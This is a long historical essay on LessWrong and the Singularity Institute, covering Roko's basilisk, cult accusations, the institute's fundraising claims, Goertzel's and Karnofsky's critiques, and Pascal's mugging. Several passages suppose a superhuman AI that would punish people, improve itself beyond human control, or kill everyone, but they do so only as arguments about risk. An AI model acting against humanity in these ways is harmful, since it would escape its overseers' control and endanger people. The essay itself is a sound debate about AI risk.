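Yudkowsky believed that online communities needed firm moderators. In a 2009 post he said that members who question their moderators can kill a community, and that moderators "need urging on, not restraining". He thought people from universities did not realise how much universities do to keep troublemakers out.

In July 2010 Roko, a well-known contributor, published a post suggesting that a future superhuman AI, even a well-meaning one, might have reason to punish people who knew it was possible but did not do all they could to help create it. Yudkowsky's public reply began "Listen to me very closely, you idiot". He said people should not think in detail about whether a superintelligence would blackmail them, because thinking about it is what could make the blackmail worthwhile. He deleted the post and banned further discussion of the idea, and Roko left the site. Later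 that year Roko wrote that he wished he had never come across the link that first led him to think about transhumanism and the singularity, so he seems to have regretted the ideas themselves as well as the way Yudkowsky had treated him.

The first comment on multifoliaterose's post in August came from a fairly new member, who called the episode an "extreme PR disaster" and was surprised that almost nobody on the site seemed to realise it. The member thought anyone who heard this story without also seeing a great deal of LessWrong's best work would be irrational not to conclude that "some loony cult thing" was going on. LessWrong had also lost one of its few contributors who could write for outsiders.

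A long-time reader agreed, but stayed after learning from years of reading that most members were sane. The reader now thought the institute less likely to succeed and had seriously considered whether Yudkowsky had gone mad. Another member had reacted to the quarrel with "That's confusing and doesn't make sense" rather than outrage, and wondered whether that had been a mistake.

Members defended the deletion on two grounds. The first was that the idea might slightly raise the chance of a hostile AI. One commenter called this silly, because nobody could estimate the effect well enough to know whether the idea raised or lowered that chance. The commenter added that deleting posts for this reason made members look like "a bunch of paranoid nutjobs", which would hinder their work and might itself increase the danger. The second ground was that the idea distressed some readers. This is a more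 ordinary reason to delete a post, and a moderator can act on it without insulting the author.

The argument continued for months. *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* compared a moderator who deletes whatever he thinks is dangerous to read, and bans people who repeat it, with a music company that threatens to sue anyone who pirates an album. It asked whether either was blackmail. As its title suggests, readers voted the post down. A commenter elsewhere objected that people who say they must hide something for the public good are asking for trust, and that Yudkowsky had not achieved enough to earn it. Outsiders who already doubted his claims about his abilities had more reason to agree.

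The deletion did not even keep the idea secret. Under the name "Roko's basilisk", it became one of the best-known things about LessWrong. People who had never read a post on probability theory knew that the site had once banned an idea for being dangerous.

### Scoring LessWrong as a cult

Members were so used to being called a cult that they had a joke word for it, "phyg". This is "cult" with each letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet, and they used it so that search engines would not connect the site with the real word.

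In the August 2010 discussion, one member said that LessWrong did not behave like a cult, because when one person criticised it, many others joined in. Another replied that singularitarianism, transhumanism and cryonics probably were cults in at least some senses. A third said that the three movements met none of the seven sets of criteria on Wikipedia's page of cult checklists, even though anti-cult activists had written the lists and had every reason to make them broad. This was wrong about at least one list, which was written by Eileen Barker, a sociologist who studied the Unification Church and disputed the idea that it brainwashed its recruits.

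A critic took up the challenge and scored LessWrong on Barker's six criteria and on eight from another writer, Shirley Harrison. A defender then went through most of the same items. They disagreed mainly about these:

| Criterion | The critic | The defender |
|---|---|---|
| Others make members' important decisions (Barker) | Many members signed up for cryonics on the advice of Yudkowsky and Hanson | Most members have not signed up, and voters reward people who doubt it |
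| A division into "us" and "them" that is not open to discussion (Barker) | Theism is a common target, and posts in its favour are unwelcome | Members have discussed theism and rejected it, but they still value the work of Robert Aumann, a religious mathematician |
| A leader with a special mission (Harrison) | Yudkowsky thinks he is uniquely qualified for his | He would welcome anybody who was clearly better qualified |
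| Revealed doctrine (Harrison) | Members tell anyone who argues to read the Sequences | Nobody claims the Sequences are infallible, and members welcome intelligent disagreement |
| Separation from family and friends (Harrison) | Members feel superior to their relatives, and imagine a future without those who refused cryonics | This is a wild exaggeration |
| Unpaid work that enriches the leader (Harrison) | Volunteers help the institute, which pays Yudkowsky | By this standard, anyone who promotes the charity they work for is running a cult |

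Neither of them thought that Yudkowsky claimed divine authority, though the critic remarked that some people would say he was trying to create a god. The critic found no deceptive recruitment or misuse of money. Both accepted that the community was firmly focused on a goal, which is Barker's last criterion, but ordinary campaigns, such as one to save a local library, also meet it.

The defender offered to give $50 to a charity of the critic's choice if Yudkowsky's pay was far above the average for researchers at similar nonprofits. Someone looked up the institute's tax return, which listed his 2008 pay as $88,610, and compared that with his town's median income of $69,000. Few people would associate that salary with a cult leader's wealth, but the comparison didn't settle the bet because nobody looked up what other nonprofits paid.

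The critic judged that LessWrong met about four of Barker's six criteria and about five of Harrison's eight. The defender counted between two and four of Barker's and between two and six of Harrison's, so their counts hardly differed. The critic concluded that LessWrong was likely a cult, and the defender that it probably was not. They disagreed because neither list set how many criteria a group must meet to count as a cult, and because the defender thought most of the matches were weak.

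How a group treats people who disagree is a more useful test of whether it is a cult. In 2012 Loosemore called the institute a cult-like community that ruthlessly suppressed dissent, and said that voters now heavily downvoted almost anything he wrote. Other members replied that Karnofsky's long criticism of the institute had just received an enormous number of upvotes. Loosemore thought members were being polite to Karnofsky because he controlled money they wanted. But few of the voters can have worked for the institute, and plenty of people on the site did not support giving it money. Muehlhauser added that Yudkowsky had suggested him as the institute's director even though the two had long disagreed about matters fundamental to it.

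Loosemore's complaint had some basis. Another member noticed that somebody seemed to have gone through Loosemore's old comments and downvoted them regardless of content, including some that readers had originally liked. LessWrong members treated a careful critic from outside very well, but could treat someone they had already labelled a nuisance quite badly. Many ordinary groups do the same, but a newcomer with an objection could not know which treatment to expect.

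### Algernoq's reasons for keeping his distance

In July 2014 Algernoq, the critic whose rumour about a doctoral student turned out to be largely mistaken, wrote *Why I Am Not a Rationalist*. He explained why he took only a small part in the community, and why several friends took none and had warned him that it was a cult. Strange ideas did not bother him, since he had signed up for cryonics, hoped to defeat ageing and thought Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story was outstanding.

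He had found the meetups very open to newcomers. Anyone who picked up the vocabulary and some of the standard opinions gained a set of friends and things to do. But he thought joining in drew people away from everyone else, partly by encouraging contempt for "less-rational Normals". The recruiting, through the Harry Potter story and meetups near major universities, seemed to him aimed at socially awkward intellectuals who had few friends nearby and wanted to belong to something important. He included himself in this description.

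He also doubted that members benefited much. He wrote that self-help movements pick a common problem, blame it on some cause, and sell a long plan for removing that cause, which never quite succeeds. LessWrong blamed unhappiness, failure and even future extinction on a lack of rationality, and offered the Sequences and meetups as the plan. Most of the successful members he knew of had been successful before they found the site. He compared too much reasoning to spending 25% of a car journey on planning that cuts the driving by 5%. On a four-hour drive, that would mean planning for about an hour and a quarter to save twelve minutes.

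Several people said he had cause and effect the wrong way round. One agreed that LessWrong attracted socially awkward intellectuals and that many members felt some contempt for less rational people, but blamed this on American geek culture. On this account, many geeks remember being bullied at school by more popular people, console themselves by thinking that they are cleverer and morally better, and bring that attitude to LessWrong. This explanation is plausible, but it would not comfort a visitor who was treated with contempt.

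Another member compared joining LessWrong to joining a martial arts club, which also takes up evenings that people used to spend with other friends. This member thought that a cult, by contrast, requires its members to cut off outsiders. Someone else said that finding the community was like discovering delicious food after a lifetime of gruel, so members might prefer each other's company without despising anyone. Still, the comparison suggests that some members had found their previous conversations unsatisfying.

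Recruiting was not very effective either. A member who had translated much of the Sequences into Slovak wrote an introductory article that 6,000 people read and 1,000 liked. He guessed that 200 to 300 of those who liked it lived in his city, but nobody new came to the next meetup. He was sorry that Algernoq seemed to have no group of his own, and advised him to try local charities. He decided against recommending LessWrong, partly because it would "feel cultish".

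Algernoq's critics had less to offer on the question of success. One said that the site had made them right more often. Another had come for polite but vigorous discussion and had never expected to get rich. The Slovak translator still hoped for a kind of training that would produce "visible awesome results", which suggests that he had not seen it yet. Finding out whether the site helped would have required comparing its readers with similar people who did not read it. Nobody did this, although someone joked that LessWrong was the experimental group and Reddit's atheism forum was the control.

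The translator had first asked how LessWrong had given Algernoq such a false impression, and whether members were really so bad at explaining themselves. Someone who had seen this attitude across the community called it abrasive, because it assumed that anyone who disagreed must have misunderstood. Another member said he had considered and rejected the possibility that Algernoq was right. He promised to buy and eat a hat if more than two regular commenters believed that rationality guaranteed correct answers or would solve all their problems. He was probably right that so few did, since the Sequences say repeatedly that people reason badly even when they try. But Algernoq had also been describing what people at meetups seemed to expect from rationality, which quoting the Sequences could not disprove.

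### What the Sequences promised

Eleven years later Ozy Brennan, a member of the community who identifies as a rationalist, described the same expectation in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan investigated why perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs had grown up among rationalists. The best known, the Zizians, have links to six violent deaths. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with such groups, as well as people who knew the community's early years.

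According to Brennan, the Sequences implicitly promised that somebody had worked out an art of thinking better, and that readers who learned it could solve all their problems, become brilliant and happy, and join a small elite that would shape the future of humanity. Brennan says flatly that this is not true. People arrived hoping that a trustworthy authority would remake their minds and give them a part in the plan to save the world. They found ordinary people muddling through, whose mental techniques could all be learned from a first course in statistics and a good therapy workbook.

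Brennan does not think the community as a whole is a cult, and describes it as mostly mutual support and summer barbecues. Several interviewees said that the Sequences contain the raw material for a cult, but Yudkowsky has shown little interest in running one. He has stayed out of community-building, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages members from isolating themselves. This fits the 2010 checklists quite well, since the critic's points were strongest on what readers believed and weakest on what Yudkowsky made them do.

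The article also partly supports Algernoq's complaint about lonely recruits. Brennan argues that the promise appeals most to people with serious problems, who are also the least able to leave a group that treats them badly. The ten interviews can't show how common this was, because Brennan knew many of the people personally and sought out groups that had gone wrong. Most of those groups became notorious long after 2013.

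Some people in the same position did well. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, an early group house that aimed to recruit talented young rationalists. Residents there learned to drive, found programming jobs and wrote posts for LessWrong. Brennan found that groups with practical work like this usually stayed healthy, while those that spent ten hours at a time discussing each other's psychology often did not. Blume got out of bed by thinking that the "lightcone", the region of the universe that people's actions could ever affect, depended on his learning to program. He remembers it as a happy time but thinks nobody could live like that forever.

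## Talk of human extinction and of saving the world

Others besides Blume connected an ordinary task with the fate of the universe. Muehlhauser called his 2012 list of research problems "So You Want to Save the World", though he admitted the title was cheeky. In a 2007 post, Yudkowsky told readers that if they had to choose between saving one life and saving everybody, they should "save the world. Please." In a 2008 paper, he wrote that a superhuman AI would not have to hate people to kill them, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

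Much of what the institute published was far duller. A visitor who started with its December 2010 fundraising appeal, *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, would have found a fairly ordinary charity. The appeal counts the staff's conference presentations and reports that over 600 people came to that year's Singularity Summit.

### Extinction, a small team and a donation

People who disliked the talk of saving the world were often reacting to three claims made by the institute's supporters: that a superhuman AI would kill everyone by default, that a small group of people could prevent this, and that the best way to help was to give that group money. Someone can believe the first claim and doubt the other two, since governments, universities or companies might also deal with a danger to everybody.

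The institute seldom said outright that nobody else could do the job, although Yudkowsky's 2010 answer about the meteorite came close. In 2001 it was designing Flare, a programming language for writing an AI. The foreword to Flare's documentation, quoted by Ben Garfinkel in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), is titled "Earth Needs Flare". In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers with some deep insights building "a brain in a box in a basement" that then rewrote its own code. If a small group could end the world that way, another might save it by building such an AI first. This scenario has held up poorly, since the most capable AI systems have come from companies that spend billions on computing.

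In the closing talk of the 2009 Summit, Salamon made the case for donations with what she called a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that she put the risk from AI at 7% and the number of lives at stake at about 7 billion, which comes to 490 million expected deaths. Its blogger wrote that such estimates "always have a touch of the absurd about them". Around the same time, Salamon told a LessWrong member who was choosing between two charities that, as a very crude guess, the institute saved about eight lives per dollar. GiveWell estimated at the time that its favourite charity saved a life for a little under $1,000, so by these figures a donation to the institute would save nearly 8,000 times as many lives.

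Some readers were delighted by the estimate of eight lives saved per dollar. One calculated that $150 would save as many people as Oskar Schindler did, and was sorry that the warm feeling did not grow in proportion. A skeptical reader replied that the estimate was so unlikely to begin with that believing it would require a great deal of evidence, and that acting on sketchy arguments with extreme conclusions was generally a bad strategy.

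Salamon had told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, but she had also said that the bargain seemed robust. Muehlhauser later said that it was nowhere near robust, and Salamon came to agree. She lowered her estimate, though she still thought it was high.

### The "rapture of the nerds"

Some Christians expect a rapture, in which God will suddenly take believers up to heaven before the world's last troubles. A character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", and critics have used versions of the joke ever since. The joke implies that clever people who gave up religion have rebuilt it around computers, with a coming end of the world, an all-powerful being and eternal life for those who prepare.

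Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison at length in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He mostly studied popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Geraci argued that these books follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, whose writers felt out of place in a corrupt world, expected a new one soon, and hoped to live in it in purified bodies. In Moravec's version, the purified body is a computer running a copy of a person's mind. Geraci also thought these promises helped win prestige and money for research.

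The institute's circle fit this pattern in several ways, including the hope of defeating death and the feeling of knowing something that most people could not see. When Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in 2011, it listed among its activities "Evangelism", meaning getting more people interested in its work. In *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011), someone from the institute complained that Jasen Murray, who had answered GiveWell's questions that year, had not represented its positions well.

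Unlike a religious apocalypse, the institute's view of the future didn't guarantee believers a happy ending. The institute expected a badly designed AI to kill everyone, including its own supporters, and nothing ensured that anybody would design a good one. Outsiders often missed this and took its members for followers of Kurzweil, who was much more optimistic. John Horgan made this mistake when he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, and he admitted in Scientific American that the interview had gone badly as a result. He still mentioned the geneticist Francis Collins, "who believes Jesus rose from the dead", immediately before introducing Yudkowsky.

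Journalists who understood the message could make it sound just as strange. Reason (2007) reported that the "technosavants" at the second Summit were wondering whether a superhuman AI would turn the whole Earth, "including the messy organic bits like us", into material for computing.

The likeness helps to explain why many listeners stopped listening, and perhaps why some believers found the idea so attractive. It is also weak evidence against the prediction. People have announced the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong, so a listener who knows nothing else about a new announcement should start out doubtful. (A correct one would have left nobody to record it, which makes the record look a little better for the doubters than it should.)

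Religious history cannot show whether the prediction about AI is true, because a machine's values depend on how people build it. In 1914 bombs that could destroy a city existed only in a novel by H. G. Wells, and 31 years later two such bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A listener has to judge the prediction about AI by the argument for it.

### Goertzel asks for the argument

Ben Goertzel looked for that argument and said he could not find it. He was an unusual critic because he was trying to build an AI with general intelligence himself and had held the title of Director of Research at the institute. The institute had helped fund the start of his project, OpenCog, in 2008. The relationship cooled after Vassar became president, but Goertzel remained an adviser and enjoyed speaking at the Summits.

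In October 2010 he wrote about OpenCog on his blog, and people influenced by the institute filled the comments. Several said they hoped the project would fail so that he would not kill everybody. One told him that going ahead without being completely sure it was safe meant "you're committing the Holocaust". Others sent him similar messages privately.

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, agreed that AI might wipe out humanity. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to a much stronger claim, that anyone who built an advanced AI without some proof of its safety was "highly likely" to cause human extinction. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had never seen a clear argument for this claim in one place, so he put one together from what supporters had told him and answered each step.

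| Step in the argument | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people | Plausible, but great intelligence may tend to bring a sense of connection with other beings |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose them | Human values have kept changing and seem fairly robust |
| Once an AI is clever enough, it will probably improve itself very quickly, and people will not be able to stop it | Possible, but only after an AI has obviously matched a very intelligent person, and progress to that point will be gradual |
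| Unless its designers have proved it friendly, such an AI will probably not respect people's right to exist | Nobody can estimate this before experimenting with early systems |

He also doubted that anyone could prove a real AI safe. A proof would depend on current physics, which may change, and on an exact definition of "friendly", which nobody had. He proposed building simple systems first, such as artificial toddlers and video game characters, and studying how they behaved before deciding what to do next. He thought that advanced AI could cure diseases, and that giving it up out of speculative fear would amount to "killing my grandma".

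One LessWrong reader thought Goertzel had misstated the second step. For this reader, the danger was more that programmers would get an AI's values wrong at the start, because they underestimated how complicated human values are, than that the values would drift later. This version is harder to answer because Goertzel himself called human values "nebulous and fuzzy". That description counts against the institute's hope of a proof, but it supports the worry about programmers.

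Goertzel also named Hanson, Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as people who knew the institute's views well and did not accept the Scary Idea. Bostrom was a doubtful example, because his book *Superintelligence*, published four years later, had a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" in which his answer was much closer to the institute's than to Goertzel's.

In 2012 Muehlhauser asked Goertzel whether he still held these opinions, and he did. Their *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) discusses a lecture that Salamon gave to Goertzel's students at Rutgers University in 2010. As Goertzel remembered it, she told them that a superhuman AI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was "ALMOST SURE to destroy humanity". When he asked why, she answered that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unfriendly.

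Goertzel objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give a roughly human-like mind friendly-looking goals and raise it carefully. Salamon replied that there was still some risk, and that with so much at stake it was better to be safe than sorry. Goertzel said he had had nearly the same conversation with five other people from the institute, including Yudkowsky and Vassar.

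Goertzel asked the institute to publicly give up the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. "I have the same complaint", Muehlhauser replied, and he agreed that nobody had published a clear, formal argument to his satisfaction. He said he was as frustrated as Goertzel when people answered such questions by pointing to LessWrong. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after working through the argument properly.

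Muehlhauser and Salamon had just written an introductory chapter that made only milder claims, for example that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could destroy everything we value". Goertzel found this almost obvious, and it was far weaker than what the institute's people told him in conversation, emails and blog comments. An outsider who heard "almost sure" from a speaker and then read "could" in the chapter might reasonably wonder which one the institute believed.

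Some readers thought the argument was simple and had been available all along. One reader gave it in four steps: an AI that improves itself fast will become enormously powerful, its goals will then become fixed, almost any goals that leave out something people value will lead to disaster, and an AI will not arrive at human values by itself. This reader considered only the first step speculative. Another replied that the other three also lacked impressive technical support, but that the optimists' case did too, since nobody had built such a machine.

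Goertzel said in the dialogue that he suspected extrasensory perception was real, and that a superhuman AI was unlikely to fill the universe with images of Mickey Mouse because that goal was "out of sync with the Cosmos". One reader thought much less of him as a careful thinker afterwards. But his complaint about the missing argument did not depend on either claim, and the institute's own director had accepted it.

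### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

The "better safe than sorry" argument requires only a small chance of disaster, so it is much easier to defend than the claim that disaster is "almost sure". It also reminded people of Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even someone who thinks God unlikely to exist should live as a believer, because the possible reward is infinite.

Supporters of work on existential risk sometimes counted everyone who might live in the future if humanity survived. One LessWrong commenter calculated that giving $1 a year saved an expected 10<sup>18</sup> (a billion billion) lives. Discounting future lives by 5% a year for 300 years divides that number by about 2.3 million, which still leaves more than 400 billion. With numbers this large, the probability of success hardly seems to matter. Many people, including Karnofsky, have taken that as a sign that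 something is wrong with the reasoning.

Yudkowsky coined the standard name for the problem of tiny probabilities of enormous harm dominating expected-value calculations. In *Pascal's Mugging*, an October 2007 post, he imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the number of victims is large enough, multiplying it by even a minute probability gives enough expected deaths to outweigh the loss of five dollars.

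Treating bigger threats as less believable does not help much. One common rule halves the probability of a claim for every extra binary digit needed to state it, so ten more digits make it about a thousand times less likely. But those ten digits can easily make the number of victims a million times larger, or far more. Yudkowsky was sure that he did not want to pay, but could not say which rule of reasoning forbade it. He had discussed the puzzle with three friends in 2006 without finding a satisfactory answer, and he invited philosophers to try. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) presents the puzzle as a dialogue in which the mugger insists that his powers are finite and Pascal hands over his wallet.

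Yudkowsky said repeatedly that people worried about existential risk should not argue from tiny probabilities. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he wrote that anyone who plans a life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail, unless they have underestimated the chance. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi to take the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction seriously. Fermi called it remote. When a colleague, Isidor Rabi, asked what he meant, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if we may die of it.

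Yudkowsky thought the danger from AI was of this kind. He eventually lost patience with people who called it a Pascal's wager and wrote three times in capitals: *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*. Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, wrote that the worry about Pascal's wagers is unlikely to apply to a risk of one in ten or one in a hundred, or even to somewhat smaller ones. Brennan, in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, asked people who work on AI safety how likely extinction was in the next decade, and they gave figures like 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%.

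Salamon's 7% was not a tiny probability either, but one donation would change it by only a tiny amount. Saving eight lives per dollar, out of 7 billion, means that each dollar reduces the chance of extinction by about one in 900 million. One vote hardly ever decides an election, yet few people call voting irrational for that reason alone. The comparison with Pascal is therefore unfair to the institute if the overall risk really is several percent. Showing that it was required the argument that Goertzel had asked for, because a person who mistakes a one in a million risk for a one in ten risk is acting on a tiny probability, just like somebody who pays the mugger.

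### The nanotechnology warning

Before Yudkowsky came to fear AI, he predicted a catastrophe from nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom. In an essay last updated in 1999, when he was about twenty, he wrote that it would probably arrive suddenly and "no later than 2010". He thought it was powerful enough to destroy the planet and that people were virtually certain to misuse it on purpose. He saw creating a superhuman AI first as the only way out. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute.

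The technology did not arrive, and within a few years Yudkowsky had decided that the AI he had wanted to speed up was the greater danger. In 2022, Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, used the episode to argue that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to others who had thought hard about AI. He thought Yudkowsky tended to hold dramatic views with too much confidence. He admitted that he had deliberately chosen bad predictions, and that a complete survey would make Yudkowsky look better.

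In 2001 the institute expected its AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. This is another of his examples, but it is weaker than it looks because the institute called the estimate "only a guess".

One critic of Garfinkel's post compared the nanotechnology example to digging up somebody's old high-school essays and criticising their views on communism or criminal justice. The critic argued that most people have had foolish opinions at that age, and that Yudkowsky had been honest enough to publish his. Yudkowsky's website asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He has also written about "a certain teenaged futurist" who expected a nanotechnology war before 2015, and argued that it was unfair to judge a writer of 1999 by forecasting standards that he and others adopted later.

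Garfinkel answered that very few twenty-year-olds conclude that a new technology will kill everyone within about a decade and then spend years working on an organisation to prevent it. This is a good reply to the school essay comparison. But Yudkowsky's failed nanotechnology forecast is only modest evidence about his later AI forecast, because the case about AI does not depend on when nanotechnology arrives. The failure is a reason to pay more attention to his arguments than to how sure he sounds. It probably put off few newcomers before 2013, since Garfinkel thought that even in 2022 new members tended not to know about it.

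### Saying it plainly

Someone who thinks extinction is likely but says only that AI "raises important questions" misleads people about what they would most want to know. Garfinkel wrote that extreme claims can lead listeners to dismiss the whole concern, and that speakers who express a lot of uncertainty find it easier to get people to listen. He still thought nobody should misrepresent how worried they are, because dishonesty is so corrosive. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he still called extremely high.

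Softer language would not have satisfied Goertzel, who was already annoyed that the institute sounded milder in print than in person. He told Muehlhauser that he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity. He wanted people who had only an intuition to say so. A speaker can meet that request and still be frank by giving a probability and the reasons for it, without comparing a programmer to the perpetrators of the Holocaust.

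In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, stated their view in the title of a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some reviewers made the old complaint about tone. Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual in The New York Times, and Adam Becker found it condescending in The Atlantic. But David Shariatmadari of The Guardian thought it was clearly written and had more trouble with its conclusions.

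## Holden Karnofsky: why he kept his distance and what changed his mind

Karnofsky recorded his doubts about the institute more fully than any other outsider, and later explained why he had dropped many of them. He started GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007 to find charities with good evidence behind them. The same year he met several people from the institute's circle, including Vassar and Shulman. He tells most of the story in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, a long personal document published in 2016 by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. He relied on memory for the early years, but his account agrees with what he published at the time.

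### An outsider who liked the style

Many of the things that bothered other newcomers appealed to Karnofsky. He enjoyed Overcoming Bias and later read nearly all of the Sequences. He liked people who spelled out why they believed things, wrote at length about their own thinking and cared more about intense debate than about politeness. He spent some of his free time with those who lived in New York. In a short GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion".

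In the same post, he said he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. He had seen no accomplishment from the community that he would call impressive. In his experience, its members could be hard to work with, failed at fairly achievable things, and ran organisations worse than most people who run them. Yet the institute's staff seemed to think they might build human-level AI themselves, well ahead of anybody else.

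Their arguments also struck him as thin. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, for example, concludes in about five pages that anyone who wants the greatest total good should simply try to minimise existential risk. Karnofsky tried arguments like this on his friends, who generally found them "crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". In the comments on the 2010 post, he complained that most arguments for focusing on existential risk would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the staff. This is a sharp objection, because the case for giving to a charity should get weaker if the charity is badly run.

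Some of his acquaintances in the community thought he was falling for the absurdity heuristic. He had worried about this too and could not rule it out. But he consciously reasoned that the combination of a strange conclusion, a short argument and a lack of practical success suggested that these people had missed something. He thought someone with more experience might have noticed the problem without being able to put it into words.

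Karnofsky even distrusted his own liking for the community. He suspected that he and its members both gave too much weight to arguments phrased in a particular kind of language, and he wanted to become more like people who got things done. Shorter texts or more modest spokesmen would not have eased this worry, because his enjoyment of the texts was part of it.

When Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, he told them that the people best placed to judge their arguments mostly ignored them or shared his objections. The staff named Thiel and Tallinn as impressive supporters. They said Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal, found none, and become a donor.

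Karnofsky suggested that a group with rare insight into AI should be able to produce something useful and harmless along the way, such as software for speech recognition or translation. The institute's staff worried that publishing anything generally useful for building AI might bring dangerous AI closer. They partly blamed their short list of achievements on changes of direction, such as dropping the Flare programming language, but agreed that his was "a fair perspective as an outsider". In the LessWrong discussion *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, a reader was surprised that nobody had addressed Karnofsky's main point, that the institute did not seem to be doing anything impressive even if all its premises were true.

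### The criticism of May 2012

People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute, and in May 2012 Karnofsky published his answer, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong. The people who had read a draft included Alexander Kruel, who had asked the institute for its evidence in 2010, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

Karnofsky thought that even an AI with carefully designed "Friendly" goals would very probably cause a disaster, because its builders would be relying entirely on an untested theory. He thought it safer to build AI as a tool like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the decision to the user. He also expected future technology to make the institute's theory irrelevant.

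The rest of the post was about the organisation. He knew it might look mean-spirited, but he believed the staff would rather hear everything he thought than have him spare their feelings. He told them that this belief was high praise.

Karnofsky first criticized the quality of the institute's arguments. Although one of its main aims was to make people aware of the risk from AI, he had read a very large share of its publications without finding a clear answer to his objections. He did not claim to have refuted its arguments, which he found too vague to refute. Members could not reasonably tell him to read the Sequences, because he had already read most of them, along with the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, and said they had little bearing on his objections.

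Karnofsky also reasoned that if claims with such enormous implications were well argued, they should have won over more impressive people. Supporters had mentioned Thiel and Kurzweil, but he had watched both men speak at Singularity Summits and thought they disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, whereas the institute expected advanced AI to be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from openness and strong institutions. Karnofsky guessed that they might be supporting the Summit, or ambitious technology in general, and said that a clear public statement from either man in favour of the institute's specific arguments would shift his views somewhat. He was right to be careful, because a donation is much weaker evidence of agreement than an explanation of the donor's reasons.

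Karnofsky also wanted the institute to test itself against the outside world, and suggested that it try to make inventions people would pay for or win over people who were not already sympathetic. A charity that hopes to prevent a disaster decades from now can carry on for years without learning whether its work is any good, whereas a company with a bad product finds out fairly soon because it loses customers. The institute's published goals were either very basic, like designing a new website, or vague, like publishing more papers.

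His last general complaint was that the institute's staff and supporters seemed to believe, without good evidence, that they were more rational than other people. The institute was setting up the Center for Applied Rationality to teach others. Karnofsky found very little in the Sequences to disagree with, but he did not think they showed that their author was especially rational, since somebody can write enjoyable and accurate essays about what makes a good basketball player without being good at basketball. He quoted Yudkowsky's own warning to be careful about defining a rationalist as anyone other than the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility", and said that the institute's people did not seem particularly impressive in wealth, awards or inventions.

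He thought this belief was harmful. A group that fails to persuade people can recheck its arguments or explain them better. But if its members believe they reason better than everyone else, they can decide that the listeners were not rational enough and leave the arguments as they are. Karnofsky thought the institute often did this. He also expected such a group to hire people who already agreed with it, listen mostly to them, and trust its untested theories too much.

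Karnofsky gave little direct evidence that the institute blamed its listeners, but multifoliaterose's report that Vassar dismissed the people put off by Yudkowsky fits the complaint. So does the stock reply "Read the Sequences". Listeners are sometimes at fault, but a group that always blames them can't notice when its own argument is the problem.

Karnofsky also complained that the staff seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books instead of the theory of Friendly AI. He also raised the theft of $118,803 from the institute in 2009, equal to 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. He had seen no public explanation from the institute that satisfied him.

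He considered reducing existential risk a promising cause and planned to investigate it further. But he advised people who cared about it to set money aside in a fund for later use. He thought this would do more for the institute's own mission than donating to the institute, partly because it would give the institute a reason to improve. Like Yudkowsky, he rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation.

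### What the institute conceded

Muehlhauser had also read a draft and told Karnofsky that his complaints were generally "either correct (especially re: past organizational competence)" or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this as a significant point in the institute's favour.

In the comments, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since September 2011. Before then, the institute had no strategic plan, kept little or no record of its donors and ignored its accountant's recommendations. When he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Many of his improvements came straight from a beginners' guide to running a nonprofit. He admitted that as an intern he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. He blamed many of these failings on "a gap in general rationality" rather than a lack of money.

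Yudkowsky answered that he had known he could not run the institute and had hoped other people could. He said donations had kept it going long enough to hire Muehlhauser. Another commenter later reported that Yudkowsky had read the same guide in 2000, when he was founding the institute.

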